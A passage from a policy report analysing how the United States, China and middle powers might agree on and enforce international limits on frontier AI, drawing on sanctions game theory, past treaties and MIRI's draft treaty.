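Economic pressure works best on a government mainly interested in economic gains. If a country expects an advanced AI model to protect it from invasion, it may accept losing some trade. Pakistan and North Korea, for example, kept their nuclear programmes despite sanctions. A military programme also needs no foreign customers, so a ban on buying its models would not affect it.

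Refusing to sell chips can still help, because even a government that doesn't care about the lost trade cannot train a very large model without enough computing power. But refusal only delays the model, and existing chips and better methods shorten the delay. Chip controls would have to continue for as long as the country wanted the model, whereas a commercial penalty could end once the country found it cheaper to comply.

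The promise of relief is also less valuable to such a country, which may fear that the two powers will keep their military advantage whatever it does. An offer of protection might then change its decision more than a harsher penalty would.

### Whether two rivals would hold to a joint refusal

The hardest condition for the United States and China to meet may be carrying out the penalty together. Suppose a middle power trains a model above the ceiling, and both countries have promised to stop selling to it. Each cell in the table below shows the yearly benefit to the United States, then to China, counting both safety and sales. The values are illustrative.

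| | China refuses to sell | China sells |
|---|---|---|
| **US refuses to sell** | 8, 8 | 0, 10 |
| **US sells** | 10, 0 | 5, 5 |

The United States and China each do best by selling while the other refuses, but both are worse off if both sell. A promise not to sell can still hold if each expects the other to notice a sale and respond. China gains 2 if it sells secretly for a year, but loses 3 in every later year if the United States then starts selling too. Keeping the promise is worthwhile if China values each year's benefit at least 40 percent as much as the previous year's. If the United States takes two years to notice, that minimum rises to about 63 percent.

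Large shipments of chips would be easier to detect than cloud services, which a foreign subsidiary could provide without moving any hardware. An outsider could also tempt one of the powers to cheat by offering something more valuable than sales, such as a military base or an exclusive supply of minerals.

Companies in the countries imposing the penalty could also weaken it. Barrett found a similar problem in the Kyoto Protocol, which allowed members to stop a country that had missed its target from trading emission permits. Punishing a large buyer would reduce the income of permit sellers, and punishing a large seller would raise prices for buyers. Nvidia or Huawei would have a similar reason to oppose cutting off a large customer.

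A joint refusal is even less likely now, because the United States restricts chip sales to China. Each power also values some outsiders as partners against the other. They might jointly punish a small state that neither particularly wants as an ally. The Gulf states would be much harder to punish, because they have the money and electricity for large data centres and can buy from either side.

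## How excluded states respond: refusal, rival groups and their own agreements

Trade penalties and chip embargoes can make it costly to stay outside an agreement, but a government that thinks the agreement is unfair may stay out anyway. It can refuse to sign, join a rival group or write its own rules with other governments. Middle powers have already started to form groups and write rules on AI, although the United States and China have not yet asked them to accept a joint agreement.

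### The legitimacy argument

A rule is legitimate in other governments' eyes if they accept that its makers had the right to make it. Critics of great-power deals argue that legitimacy affects results as well as fairness. Their argument has four premises:

1. Governments carry out rules more willingly if they helped to make them.
2. An agreement that the United States and China made alone would look like joint domination.
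3. Governments that feel dominated withhold their help.
4. The agreement needs that help to work.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres took a similar view of AI in July 2026, when he told a conference in Shanghai that "every nation needs a seat at the table" (Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026)). But governments follow many rules they had no part in making. Malaysia told its data centres to comply with US chip rules, and more than a hundred countries adopted bank capital standards that twelve countries had negotiated.

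Whether a deal looks like domination depends on whom it restricts. A hotline between the US and China would not restrict other countries. A training ceiling would, but it would also bind the US and China. Capability denial would probably cause the most resentment, because American and Chinese companies could keep models that other countries were not allowed to have.

A government that resents how a rule came about may still help to enforce it, because it fears the same danger or wants something in return. Two earlier agreements show what happened when some governments refused a text that a few powerful states had written.

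### The test ban that France and China refused

In July 1963, American, British and Soviet negotiators met in Moscow and agreed in less than two weeks to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and underwater. The Partial Test Ban Treaty allowed underground tests as long as no radioactive debris crossed a border. The three governments signed it on 5 August and then opened it to other countries. More than a hundred signed within a few months, though none had taken part in the Moscow talks.

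Most of these countries had no nuclear weapons programme, so they gave up little, and they could expect less fallout. India had been calling for a halt to nuclear testing since 1954. Governments will apparently accept a text they did not write if they already want what it offers.

France and China wanted their own nuclear weapons. France had tested its first bomb in 1960 but had not yet built a hydrogen bomb. President Charles de Gaulle thought the treaty had little practical importance while the superpowers kept their arsenals, and he did not take up an American hint that France could get nuclear help if it signed. China was preparing its first test and denounced the treaty as a fraud that would protect the three powers' nuclear monopoly.

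China had no seat in the UN-backed disarmament talks in Geneva, and France left its seat empty. Both refused the treaty, so exclusion was probably not the main reason. A larger role in the drafting would not have removed either government's wish to test nuclear weapons.

China exploded its first nuclear bomb in the atmosphere in October 1964. France tested above ground until 1974 and China until 1980. Their atmospheric tests after 1963 produced about 7 percent of the explosive power of all atmospheric tests since 1945. The United States and the Soviet Union had produced most of the rest, so fallout still dropped sharply once they stopped testing in the atmosphere.

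Refusal did defeat another American aim, to keep China from getting the bomb. President John F. Kennedy had his negotiator sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about acting together against China's programme, but Khrushchev was not interested. Even so, none of the original parties withdrew from the treaty, though they could have done so with three months' notice. They could tolerate French and Chinese tests partly because they could continue their own underground. The United States carried out more nuclear tests after the treaty than before it.

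France eventually stopped testing in the atmosphere without joining the Partial Test Ban Treaty. In 1973, Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice over the fallout from its tests. The next year France announced that it would move its tests underground, and the court ruled that France's public statements were legally binding.

### The accord that Copenhagen only "took note" of

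The Copenhagen Accord of December 2009 needed the consent of the whole climate conference to have legal standing. About 25 governments worked on the text, and President Barack Obama settled the last disputes with the leaders of China, India, Brazil and South Africa. Obama then announced the deal to reporters before most delegations had seen it.

Delegates from Bolivia, Venezuela, Sudan, Tuvalu and several other countries objected during the overnight session that followed. Some attacked the way the leaders had drafted the accord. Tuvalu, a low-lying island state, also objected to the substance, because it wanted a stricter limit on warming than the accord's two degrees Celsius. The conference worked by consensus, so it could not adopt the text and only "took note" of it.

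This changed the accord's legal status but had little effect on what countries did. About 140 of them later associated themselves with it, and countries producing roughly 80 percent of world emissions submitted targets or planned actions. A year later, the conference in Cancún adopted the accord's main elements over Bolivia's objection. The United States had meanwhile withheld climate aid from Bolivia and Ecuador because they opposed the accord.

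The accord's main weakness was that its drafters let each country choose its own target. The UN Environment Programme estimated in 2010 that even if every country met its pledge, emissions in 2020 would be about 5 billion tonnes too high for the two-degree goal. Tuvalu's consent would not have closed that gap. A more open process might have avoided a year of argument about the accord's status, but it might also have produced no text.

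### What a resentful state could withhold from an AI agreement

Tuvalu could block a decision at Copenhagen even though it had almost no effect on world emissions. Countries outside a US–China agreement on AI could not block it, because the two powers would not need anyone else's vote to put it into effect. They would be in the position of France, which could not block the test ban but could add to the fallout. Their resentment would therefore matter only where they could do damage or refuse help that the two powers could not replace.

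If France resented being excluded, it could do little to undermine a US–China rule for handling crises. But it could weaken a testing standard by promoting a different one in Europe, or defeat an effort to keep dangerous AI capabilities from spreading by letting its companies publish models that have them.

Chip suppliers and countries with large data centres could refuse to help enforce a training ceiling. A ceiling could also fail if one model above it is enough to cause the harm. The test ban did not fail this way because French and Chinese tests added only a fairly small amount to a falling total.

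The test ban also suggests that including a government in negotiations is not enough to win it over if it badly wants what the agreement forbids. Inclusion may help more with countries like the Netherlands, which have no frontier model to give up but would have to explain to voters why their companies were losing sales.

### Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization

The United States and China have each been building a group of partners on AI. On 12 December 2025, officials from the United States, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom, Australia, Singapore and Israel launched Pax Silica, according to the Hudson Institute (2026). It is meant to secure the AI industry's supply of chips, minerals, energy and other inputs. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined next, and in June 2026 the European Commission signed on behalf of the European Union (European Commission, *Commission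 signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026).

China's group, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), is a formal organisation with a headquarters in Shanghai. Representatives of 29 countries, including China, Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia, signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports that Brazil and Ethiopia were also founders, and describes WAICO as an attempt to shape the rules outside the UN system. UN Secretary-General António Guterres nevertheless attended the signing, and the members promised to uphold the UN Charter.

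| Agreement | Date | Signatories | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration | December 2025 | 7 at first, 25 by August 2026 | Secure supply chains |
| AI Opportunity Statement | June 2026 | 35 | A shared approach to AI policy, led by the US |
| WAICO agreement | July 2026 | 29 at first, 38 by mid-August | AI development and governance |
| San Francisco Declaration | November 2026 | 10 at first | Protecting AI technology and infrastructure |

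The August figures for Pax Silica come from ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank. The August figures for WAICO come from ChinaTechNews' *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026), which cites the South China Morning Post.

Members of the two groups want different things from them. Pax Silica gives members access to shared investment projects and encourages them to coordinate export controls. WAICO appeals more to developing countries, and Xi Jinping promised them 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years. The American side also favours lighter regulation, and in June nearly three dozen countries signed an AI declaration that put pro-growth policies ahead of strict rules, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026).

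The San Francisco Declaration extended Pax Silica from supply to security. Its ten signatories were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and the UK (Combs (2026), in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). They agreed to treat protecting critical technology supply chains as a shared task (Deccan Chronicle (2026), in *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains*).

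The declaration's definitions include software, raw materials, technical knowledge, ports and power systems as well as chips, and the State Department proposed five working groups to deal with them. But the signatories did not agree on a common list of controlled technologies or on binding limits on exports to China, according to a Chinese report, 凤凰网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026). Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign the same week, although some EU governments feared that such broad rules would limit their freedom to set technology policy. China's foreign ministry objected to "closed and exclusive" groups.

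Both groups existed before the September 2026 summit and came out of the US–China rivalry, so they give little evidence on whether middle powers would resent a joint deal. They could also help spread one. If Washington and Beijing agreed on how to test models, each could ask its own partners to adopt the method, and the two groups together had about 60 signatories by August. But a member that joined Pax Silica to reduce its dependence on China might be unhappy if Washington made rules with Beijing.

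### Kazakhstan and the letter about choosing sides

Kazakhstan was the first Central Asian country to join Pax Silica, and it also signed the WAICO agreement (The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan’s Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026)). It has large reserves of minerals that chipmakers need, which gives both powers a reason to want it as a member. In August it was the only country known to have joined both groups.

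Its double membership alarmed American officials. On 14 August 2026, Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement. According to Stanciuc's *Pax Silica* (2026), the draft contains the line "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing" and describes joining Pax Silica as a commitment. Countries that also joined the rival framework would lose their place in the American coalition (Deccan Chronicle's *US to Tell Partners They Must Pick Sides in AI Race* (2026)).

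The draft had no date and did not mention China or WAICO by name. ChinaTechNews reported that the State Department declined to comment on it and had not sent it by mid-August. Kazakhstan does not seem to have chosen a side. In September its president signed a European-led call for controls on frontier AI. In November, *Kazakhstan Turns Its Dual AI Partnerships Into Regional Security Agenda* (Kemelova, 2026) still described the country's partnerships with both sides.

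A loyalty demand like the one in the draft would make a joint agreement harder to extend. If Kazakhstan had to leave WAICO to stay in Pax Silica, Beijing would have less influence over it and less reason to trust its data-centre inspections. A country in both groups may be one of the few hosts whose inspectors Washington and Beijing would both accept.

### A proposal for middle powers to act first

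Some AI safety researchers want middle powers to make the first agreement themselves and then press the United States and China to join. They argue that middle powers cannot win a race to superintelligence and have little influence over how safely others run it. The usual alternative, which they call the "Vassal's Wager", is to ally with one superpower and hope that it respects its ally's independence after it gains a decisive military advantage. The ally is also exposed if the superpower loses control of its own AI.

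Members would accept a system of limits and inspections similar to the one MIRI has proposed. The agreement would take effect once its signatories accounted for at least 20 percent of world GDP and 20 percent of world population. This threshold would spare the first few members from confronting a superpower alone.

Members would then restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members, and imports of AI services from them. If a country outside the inspection system carried out more dangerous research, its penalties would rise in steps, from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally total economic isolation. The agreement would set each red line and its penalty in advance, so that members acted together and the target could not easily retaliate against just one of them.

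In extreme cases, members could claim a right of self-defence before any attack took place. The drafters justify this by arguing that AI differs from nuclear weapons. Two nuclear powers can deter each other, but the drafters expect that the first country to automate AI research will gain a lead that keeps growing until nobody can resist it. However, the UN Charter lets states defend themselves against an armed attack, and few governments would now accept that training a model counts as one.

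The plan relies on the same tipping effect as the Montreal Protocol's trade ban. Eventually one superpower might join because it could then help isolate the other. But the Montreal Protocol could not take effect until its members accounted for two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it controlled. This agreement could start with about four-fifths of the world economy outside it, including the United States and China, which together produce roughly two-fifths of world GDP.

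Population would be the harder half of the threshold to meet. The European Union and India together have about 22 percent of world GDP and 23 percent of world population, so the two of them would be enough. Without India, the numbers look very different:

| Possible members | Share of world GDP | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|
| EU and India | 22% | 23% |
| EU, UK, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia | 30% | 9% |
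| The same six with Indonesia, Pakistan, Brazil and Nigeria | 34% | 21% |

If any one of the last four stayed out, the third group would miss the population threshold. Indonesia, Pakistan and Brazil are founding members of WAICO, and India has signed the San Francisco Declaration. China or the United States might therefore keep the agreement from taking effect by persuading one or two large countries not to join.

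### Pressure, dependence and Leicht's critique

Critics of the plan doubt that members would stay united under American pressure. Washington can offer one country better trade terms and threaten another with the loss of military protection, which gives members a reason to leave first. It put similar pressure on Bolivia and Ecuador after Copenhagen. One of the drafters concedes that the first version did not deal with this problem and suggests very heavy penalties for members that defect, but those penalties would deter some governments from signing.

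Another objection is that American or Chinese leaders who expect superintelligence within two to five years may accept enormous economic losses to get it first. The drafter replies that this is why the plan includes more extreme measures, and that sanctions could at least slow the superpowers' programmes while middle powers built up a military deterrent. Sanctions on chip supply could probably cause some delay, but it is much harder to imagine Canada or Japan threatening force against the United States, which defends them both.

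Members would also have to give up American AI services while their competitors kept them. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, has criticised middle-power strategies more broadly for underestimating this kind of dependence. He expects most countries to rely on frontier models built elsewhere, and advises them to secure access to those models and become strong in something the leading AI countries need, rather than try to match or stop frontier development. A government that followed this advice would use its bargaining power to get access and would have little left for a boycott.

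The drafters reply that governments would accept the losses if they believed in the danger. A leader who thinks that even the best outcome is an American-run world in which other states have lost their independence would be hard to bribe with trade terms. That may be correct, but it means the plan's threshold matters only once many governments hold this belief. Judging by what they have signed so far, most do not seem close to it.

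### What middle powers have agreed and legislated

On 21 September 2026, leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission published a short joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The first signatories included Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, Singapore, Kenya and Kazakhstan, but not France, the UK, Japan, South Korea or India. Even if the Commission's signature counts for the whole EU, these signatories represent about a quarter of world GDP and less than a tenth of world population.

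The leaders wanted mandatory testing before companies release a model, and they wanted governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards and support verification. *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026), an AFP story in The Jakarta Post, presented this as a call for binding measures, but the leaders' statement is not itself binding.

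*The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls*, a Wall Street Journal report by Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson (2026), describes a group of Western leaders who think Washington is reluctant to deal with the risks of AI. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, recruited Canada's Mark Carney by text message, and Carney proposed a global body for "technology stability". The leaders were reacting to American inaction rather than resenting a US–China deal.

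Seven weeks later, France hosted a meeting that produced a more detailed text, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, Norway, the Netherlands, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom signed it, along with nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. Neither the American nor the Chinese government signed it, nor did any Chinese company.

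The signatories of the Paris Call promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and a public collection of methods and results. The developers among them committed to mechanisms for shutting down models they control, even during training. On incidents, the governments and companies agreed only to improve existing reporting and to explore whether they needed something new. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the text lacked teeth.

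The Paris text is still useful for a testing standard because it commits OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American developers, to work on shared methods with middle powers. It could also create a problem for Washington and Beijing if they designed their own tests in private, because the two companies might then have to satisfy two sets of requirements, and European governments would have little reason to drop theirs.

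Middle powers have been slower to pass laws, though the European Union has gone further than the others. Under its AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, and the Commission can fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover. The law presumes that a model is in this category if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

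South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also sets safety duties for very large models, but the maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. Japan's 2025 law mainly promotes AI and has no penalties for companies that ignore it. None of these three laws sets a training ceiling or provides for sanctions against a country that builds superintelligence.

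## Starting with two and adding others later

A US–China agreement on AI could start with two parties and admit middle powers later. Founders can settle strict terms before admitting states that might want weaker ones, which is why Downs, Rocke and Barsoom expected treaties that start small to end up deeper. Newcomers then join on terms they did not write. China, for example, joined the WTO in 2001 after 15 years of negotiations and accepted conditions that the founders had never had to meet, including a special rule that made it easier for other members to restrict Chinese exports.

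Going first can also leave the founders worse off, because outsiders may do damage before they join and may ask for more when they are invited. Suppose South Korea would accept a ceiling on AI training today in return for a benefit worth 3. After two more years, it might be close to building a forbidden model and want 8. If leaving South Korea out lets the United States and China sign two years sooner, they might gain 4 from the extra years of restraint but later have to give South Korea 5 more.

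A country that joins later can instead demand less for joining, if going without something that members have becomes harder over time, or if what it would give up becomes less valuable. In four earlier cases, two leading states reached an understanding and a wider agreement followed.

| Subject | Two-power step | Wider agreement | Time between them | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | US–Soviet accord, June 1990 | Chemical Weapons Convention, January 1993 | 2 years 7 months | April 1997 |
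| HFC gases | US–China understanding, June 2013 | Kigali Amendment, October 2016 | 3 years 4 months | January 2019 |
| Climate | US–China announcement, November 2014 | Paris Agreement, December 2015 | 1 year 1 month | November 2016 |
| Bering Sea pollock | US–Soviet statement, June 1990 | Pollock convention, June 1994 | 4 years | December 1995 |

### Chemical weapons

In June 1990, Presidents George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to stop making chemical weapons and to cut their stocks to 5,000 tons each by 2002, with inspectors present. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that the American stock was probably 25,000 to 30,000 tons. Moscow admitted to having less than 50,000 tons, while the Pentagon estimated the Soviet stock at 75,000. Inspectors could measure only what each side destroyed, so a government that declared too little could secretly keep the rest.

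The two leaders made destroying their last chemical weapons depend on other countries. According to a summary by the White House (1990), they would cut to 500 tons each by the eighth year of a global treaty. A conference would then decide whether enough states had joined for the two countries to destroy the rest. The condition protected them against countries like Iraq, which had used poison gas in the 1980s. Many other states objected because they would have had to give up chemical weapons while the two largest owners kept some. In May 1991 Bush dropped the condition and accepted complete destruction.

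Governments had been negotiating a global ban on chemical weapons in Geneva since the early 1980s, so VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, gives the accord too much credit when it says the accord "led to" the Chemical Weapons Convention. A timeline by the Federation of American Scientists describes a US–Soviet framework of February 1990 as a way to speed up those talks. The accord probably did speed them up, since other countries had little reason to finish a ban while the two main owners of these weapons were still making or keeping them. The 1991 Gulf War also made the subject more urgent, and Australia, a middle power, supplied a compromise draft in March 1992.

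The bilateral accord never took effect. The convention replaced it, with 130 countries signing in the first three days and 193 parties today. Syria stayed out until 2013, when it joined under American and Russian pressure, weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus had killed hundreds of people. International investigators later found that Syrian forces also used chemical weapons after Syria joined. The United States and Russia had planned to start destroying most of their stocks by the end of 1992, but Russia didn't open its first large destruction plant until December 2002. Russia finished destroying its stocks in 2017, and the United States finished in 2023.

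### HFC gases

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) cool refrigerators and air conditioners. They replaced chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but they trap far more heat than carbon dioxide. In June 2013, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed to work with other countries to reduce HFCs through the Montreal Protocol, but set no limit or date for either country. The White House's *United States and China Agree to Work Together on Phase Down* (2013) estimated that a global phase-down could avoid the equivalent of 90 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2050. The White House's *United States and China Reach Agreement on Phase Down of HFCs* (2013) records that three months after the June agreement, the two leaders backed a formal negotiating group to consider an amendment to the protocol.

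India was the most important country missing from the agreement. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *US and China Agree to Phase Out Super Greenhouse Gases* (2013), a campaign group's press release, urged India and Brazil to follow. The Indian government worried about the cost of substitutes for these gases, and Gulf states doubted that the substitutes would work in extreme heat. The negotiating group did not start work until late 2015.

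Governments adopted the Kigali Amendment in October 2016 by giving reluctant countries more time. Most rich countries began cutting HFCs in 2019. China and most developing countries had to freeze their use in 2024, while India, Pakistan and the Gulf states have until 2028. Each country's limit is based on its past use, and for India's group the reference years are 2024–2026, so starting later probably also raised their limits. Some very hot countries can delay by another four years, but none had made full use of this by the end of 2025, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Looking back on 2025*.

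These concessions did not loosen the American or Chinese limits, and they helped bring in most other countries. In August 2026 Madagascar became the 174th country to ratify the amendment (International Institute of Refrigeration's *Madagascar joins global effort against climate change* (2026)). The Montreal Protocol has 198 parties.

Durwood Zaelke of IGSD, an environmental advocacy group, said in 2013 that the Obama–Xi deal made a phase-down of HFCs under the Montreal Protocol "all but inevitable". Micronesia and Mauritius had proposed an amendment in 2009, but China had resisted dealing with HFCs under the protocol until the deal removed that obstacle. An amendment by 2016 seems unlikely without the deal. India still took three more years to consent, and needed a later deadline and the prospect of money from the protocol's fund to do so.

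### The Paris Agreement

In November 2014, Obama announced that the United States would cut its greenhouse gas emissions to 26–28 percent below the 2005 level by 2025. Xi said that China's carbon dioxide emissions would peak around 2030 and that about a fifth of its energy would come from non-fossil sources by then. The two countries produced roughly two-fifths of the world's carbon dioxide emissions. No other country took part, though the European Union had adopted its own target a few weeks earlier.

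Each government chose its own target instead of accepting terms set by Washington and Beijing, and more than 180 countries had submitted one by the time the Paris conference opened a year later. This made joining easy, but the targets were fairly weak. The UN Environment Programme calculated in 2015 that even if countries carried out all their plans, emissions in 2030 would be about 12 billion tonnes too high to keep warming below two degrees.

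Governments had already decided in 2011, before the announcement, to conclude a new agreement by 2015. But the announcement helped settle one of the hardest disputes, over whether developing countries should also make commitments. The Paris Agreement copied its compromise wording that countries' responsibilities should be read "in the light of different national circumstances".

The two powers had a clearer effect on when the Paris Agreement took force. It needed 55 parties producing 55 percent of emissions to take effect. The United States and China, which produced 38 percent between them, joined together in September 2016, and the agreement took effect two months later. The United States withdrew in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. The agreement stayed in force both times it left because other members remained, whereas an agreement with only two parties would have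 ended.

### Bering Sea pollock

The Donut Hole is an area of high seas in the Bering Sea, covering about 55,000 square nautical miles between the American and Russian fishing zones. Pollock, a fish related to cod, swam through it between the two zones. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union increasingly reserved the fish in their zones for their own fleets. Foreign ships then moved into the Donut Hole (Dunlap 1994, *A Pollock-Fishing Agreement for the Central Bering Sea*). This was much like leakage, except that the two powers had mostly excluded foreigners rather than restrained themselves.

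The ships came from Japan, South Korea, China and Poland. On the high seas, only a ship's own country could enforce fishing rules against it. In 1988 the US Senate urged the government to agree with Moscow on a moratorium and enforce it anyway. The government refused to claim that power, partly because other coastal states might then have restricted American ships. In June 1990, Washington and Moscow agreed only that the situation was serious and that all the fishing states should cooperate, according to a joint statement released by the White House (1990).

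Figures from NOAA Fisheries, the US fisheries agency, show what happened in the meantime. The stock estimates are rough and cover the wider basin.

| Year | Catch in the Donut Hole (tonnes) | Estimated stock (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 363,400 | No estimate |
| 1988 | 1,395,900 | 3,993,000 |
| 1989 | 1,447,600 | 3,473,000 |
| 1991 | 293,400 | 2,138,000 |
| 1992 | 10,000 | 1,480,000 |
| 1994 | 0 | 817,000 |
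| 2009 | 0 | 183,000 |

In 1989 the fleets took about 42 percent of the estimated stock. The six countries began formal talks in February 1991 and agreed in August 1992 to stop fishing for 1993 and 1994. They gave up little by stopping, since the 1992 catch was less than 1 percent of the peak. The convention they signed in 1994 requires observers and satellite transmitters on fishing ships and lets each party board the others' vessels.

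The parties have complied, but the pollock have not come back. In 2000, a Chinese ship fished the area experimentally for 40 days and caught an estimated 43 pollock. The parties set the permitted catch at zero again for 2024, and Japan's delegation regretted that the fishery had never reopened (NOAA Fisheries' *Report of the 28th Annual Conference of the Parties to the Convention* (2024)). *An Empty Donut Hole* calls overfishing "without a doubt" the main cause of the collapse, though scientists still do not know how these fish were related to other pollock stocks. Some of the damage may have occurred in American waters. The North Pacific Fishery Management Council suspects that foreign ships fished near the Aleutian Islands and reported the catch as coming from the Donut Hole.

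The US–Soviet statement came before the convention and probably helped start the talks, but the collapse did more to produce an agreement. Coastal states acted sooner in the central Arctic Ocean. In July 2015 the United States, Russia, Canada, Norway and Denmark promised to keep their fishing vessels out of 1.1 million square miles of it, the Anchorage Daily News (2015) reported. Five more parties, including China, Japan and South Korea, signed a binding agreement with them in 2018. The three-year wait did no harm because ice had kept commercial fishing from starting.

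### What a delay would cost in AI

How safely the United States and China could start alone depends on what other countries could do before joining. A crisis rule would work almost as well if others joined years later or never did. If the two agreed on a testing standard, middle powers might adopt different methods before joining, but changing them later would be only inconvenient.

Apart from the Paris Agreement, the wider agreements took between two and a half and four years to reach a text, and longer to enter into force. The founders of a training ceiling would have less time. Under the earlier catch-up formula, an outsider with a tenfold gap would need only about two years to reach the frontier, even if it got no more chips. It would probably demand more to join as it caught up, whereas the fishing countries demanded less as the pollock disappeared. The founders would therefore do better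 to approach the countries closest to the ceiling before it took effect.

Capability denial resembles the Donut Hole most closely, because a French or Indian company could do permanent damage by publishing a dangerous model's weights while the United States and China were still negotiating with its government.

### MIRI's council of two

MIRI's draft treaty is the most detailed plan for an AI agreement that starts with two powers and grows. An Executive Council, with only the United States and China as members at first, would govern the agreement. The council would set policy, adopt the budget, approve short-notice inspections and appoint the head of a technical body for a four-year term. That body would track chips, review training runs and update technical rules. Every council decision would require consensus, and either country could veto the technical body's actions.

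Scher and colleagues describe a possible path to this treaty in six stages, which they offer as a scenario rather than a recommendation:

1. The two powers promise not to use AI for certain purposes, such as being the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids or hospitals, and start tracking chips.
2. They set up secure channels, tell each other about their most important AI systems every year and give notice of large training runs. Other countries start disclosing similar information voluntarily, in the same format.
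3. The two negotiate binding limits and test ways to check them, while more countries make commitments and help pay for research.
4. The full treaty takes effect.
5. Members use the time to work on making superintelligence safe.
6. They build it under common safeguards.

The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in September 2026 would fit the second stage. The sequence avoids part of the catch-up problem because the ceiling would come only in the fourth stage, leaving outsiders less time to gain on leaders who had stopped. But American and Chinese companies could keep building more capable models through the first three stages, and the treaty would come too late if one of those models were already dangerous.

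Countries that joined would get security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Non-members would not be allowed to own or run large groups of AI chips, and members would restrict exports to them. Taiwan could not join as a state, so Scher and colleagues suggest an arrangement modeled on its agreement with the United States and the IAEA, under which it accepts nuclear inspections without being a party to the non-proliferation treaty.

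### Fewer vetoes, and duties without a vote

Scher and colleagues want changes to the agreement to need approval from as few governments as possible, so that the parties can update it quickly as AI methods improve. The pollock convention supports their case. All six parties must ratify any amendment to it, and in 2016 Poland asked for one that would let the European Union join. By mid-2024 the amendment had not taken effect, though nobody had openly opposed it. The six also could not agree on who should host their next meeting.

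The chance of agreement depends on how willing each government is to accept a change, as well as on how many hold vetoes. If six friendly governments each had a 90 percent chance of accepting a change, and they decided independently, all six would agree about 53 percent of the time. Two rivals who each had a 70 percent chance of accepting it would agree only 49 percent of the time. Under MIRI's draft, even an emergency change to the training limits would lapse after thirty days unless both Washington and Beijing approved it, so a quarrel over Taiwan could block an unrelated update.

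The draft allows the council to add members with special power or influence over AI, but MIRI's *Summary* describes a council "initially and perhaps ultimately" made up of the US and China. Because the council works by consensus, giving Japan or the Netherlands a seat would add another veto, and the founders would lose some of the flexibility the design was meant to protect.

Without a seat, a middle power would have many duties and no vote. It could recommend amendments, but the council would not have to adopt them, and any amendment that Washington and Beijing agreed on would bind every member. A mid-sized training run in South Korea would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector. South Korea would have no such power over training runs in the United States or China, even though a dangerous model built in either country could harm South Koreans too. The two powers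 could also agree to raise the ceiling without the consent of the members that have no vote.

Leaving would also be difficult. A departing country would have to give twelve months' notice and then hand over or disable its large groups of AI chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment. For South Korea, that could mean losing its most valuable factories. The rule applies to the founders too, but the other members could hardly force either of them to obey it.

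The draft reduces this inequality a little. Only council members would pay for the regular budget, and they could invite other countries into their discussions and show them sensitive information. All parties could attend a review conference every three years. Scher and colleagues compare the council to the IAEA board, which oversees nuclear inspections, but this comparison weakens their case because that board has 35 member countries, many of them middle powers, and none has a veto.

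Governments have accepted unequal treaties before, including the non-proliferation treaty, and a government that believed superintelligence could kill everyone might accept this one. The Netherlands and South Korea would still have good reason to ask for better terms, because the plan depends on their help with chips.

The pollock convention has a fallback rule that could give them some protection without more vetoes. If its parties cannot agree on a catch limit, a formula in the treaty sets one. The limit is zero when the estimated stock is below 1.67 million tonnes, 130,000 tonnes when it is between 1.67 and 2 million, and 190,000 when it is between 2 and 2.5 million. If American and Russian scientists cannot agree on an estimate, the formula uses the American figure for one part of the basin. According to Dunlap, the other parties apparently accepted this because the United States produces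 its figures publicly and applies the resulting policies to its own fishermen.

A ceiling on training computation could work similarly. If tests showed that developers could get the same result with half the computation, the ceiling would halve automatically unless every member agreed otherwise. Middle powers would know the rule before they joined, and Washington and Beijing could not relax it on their own. Governments would still have to choose who ran the tests, and some would trust neither an American nor a Chinese laboratory.
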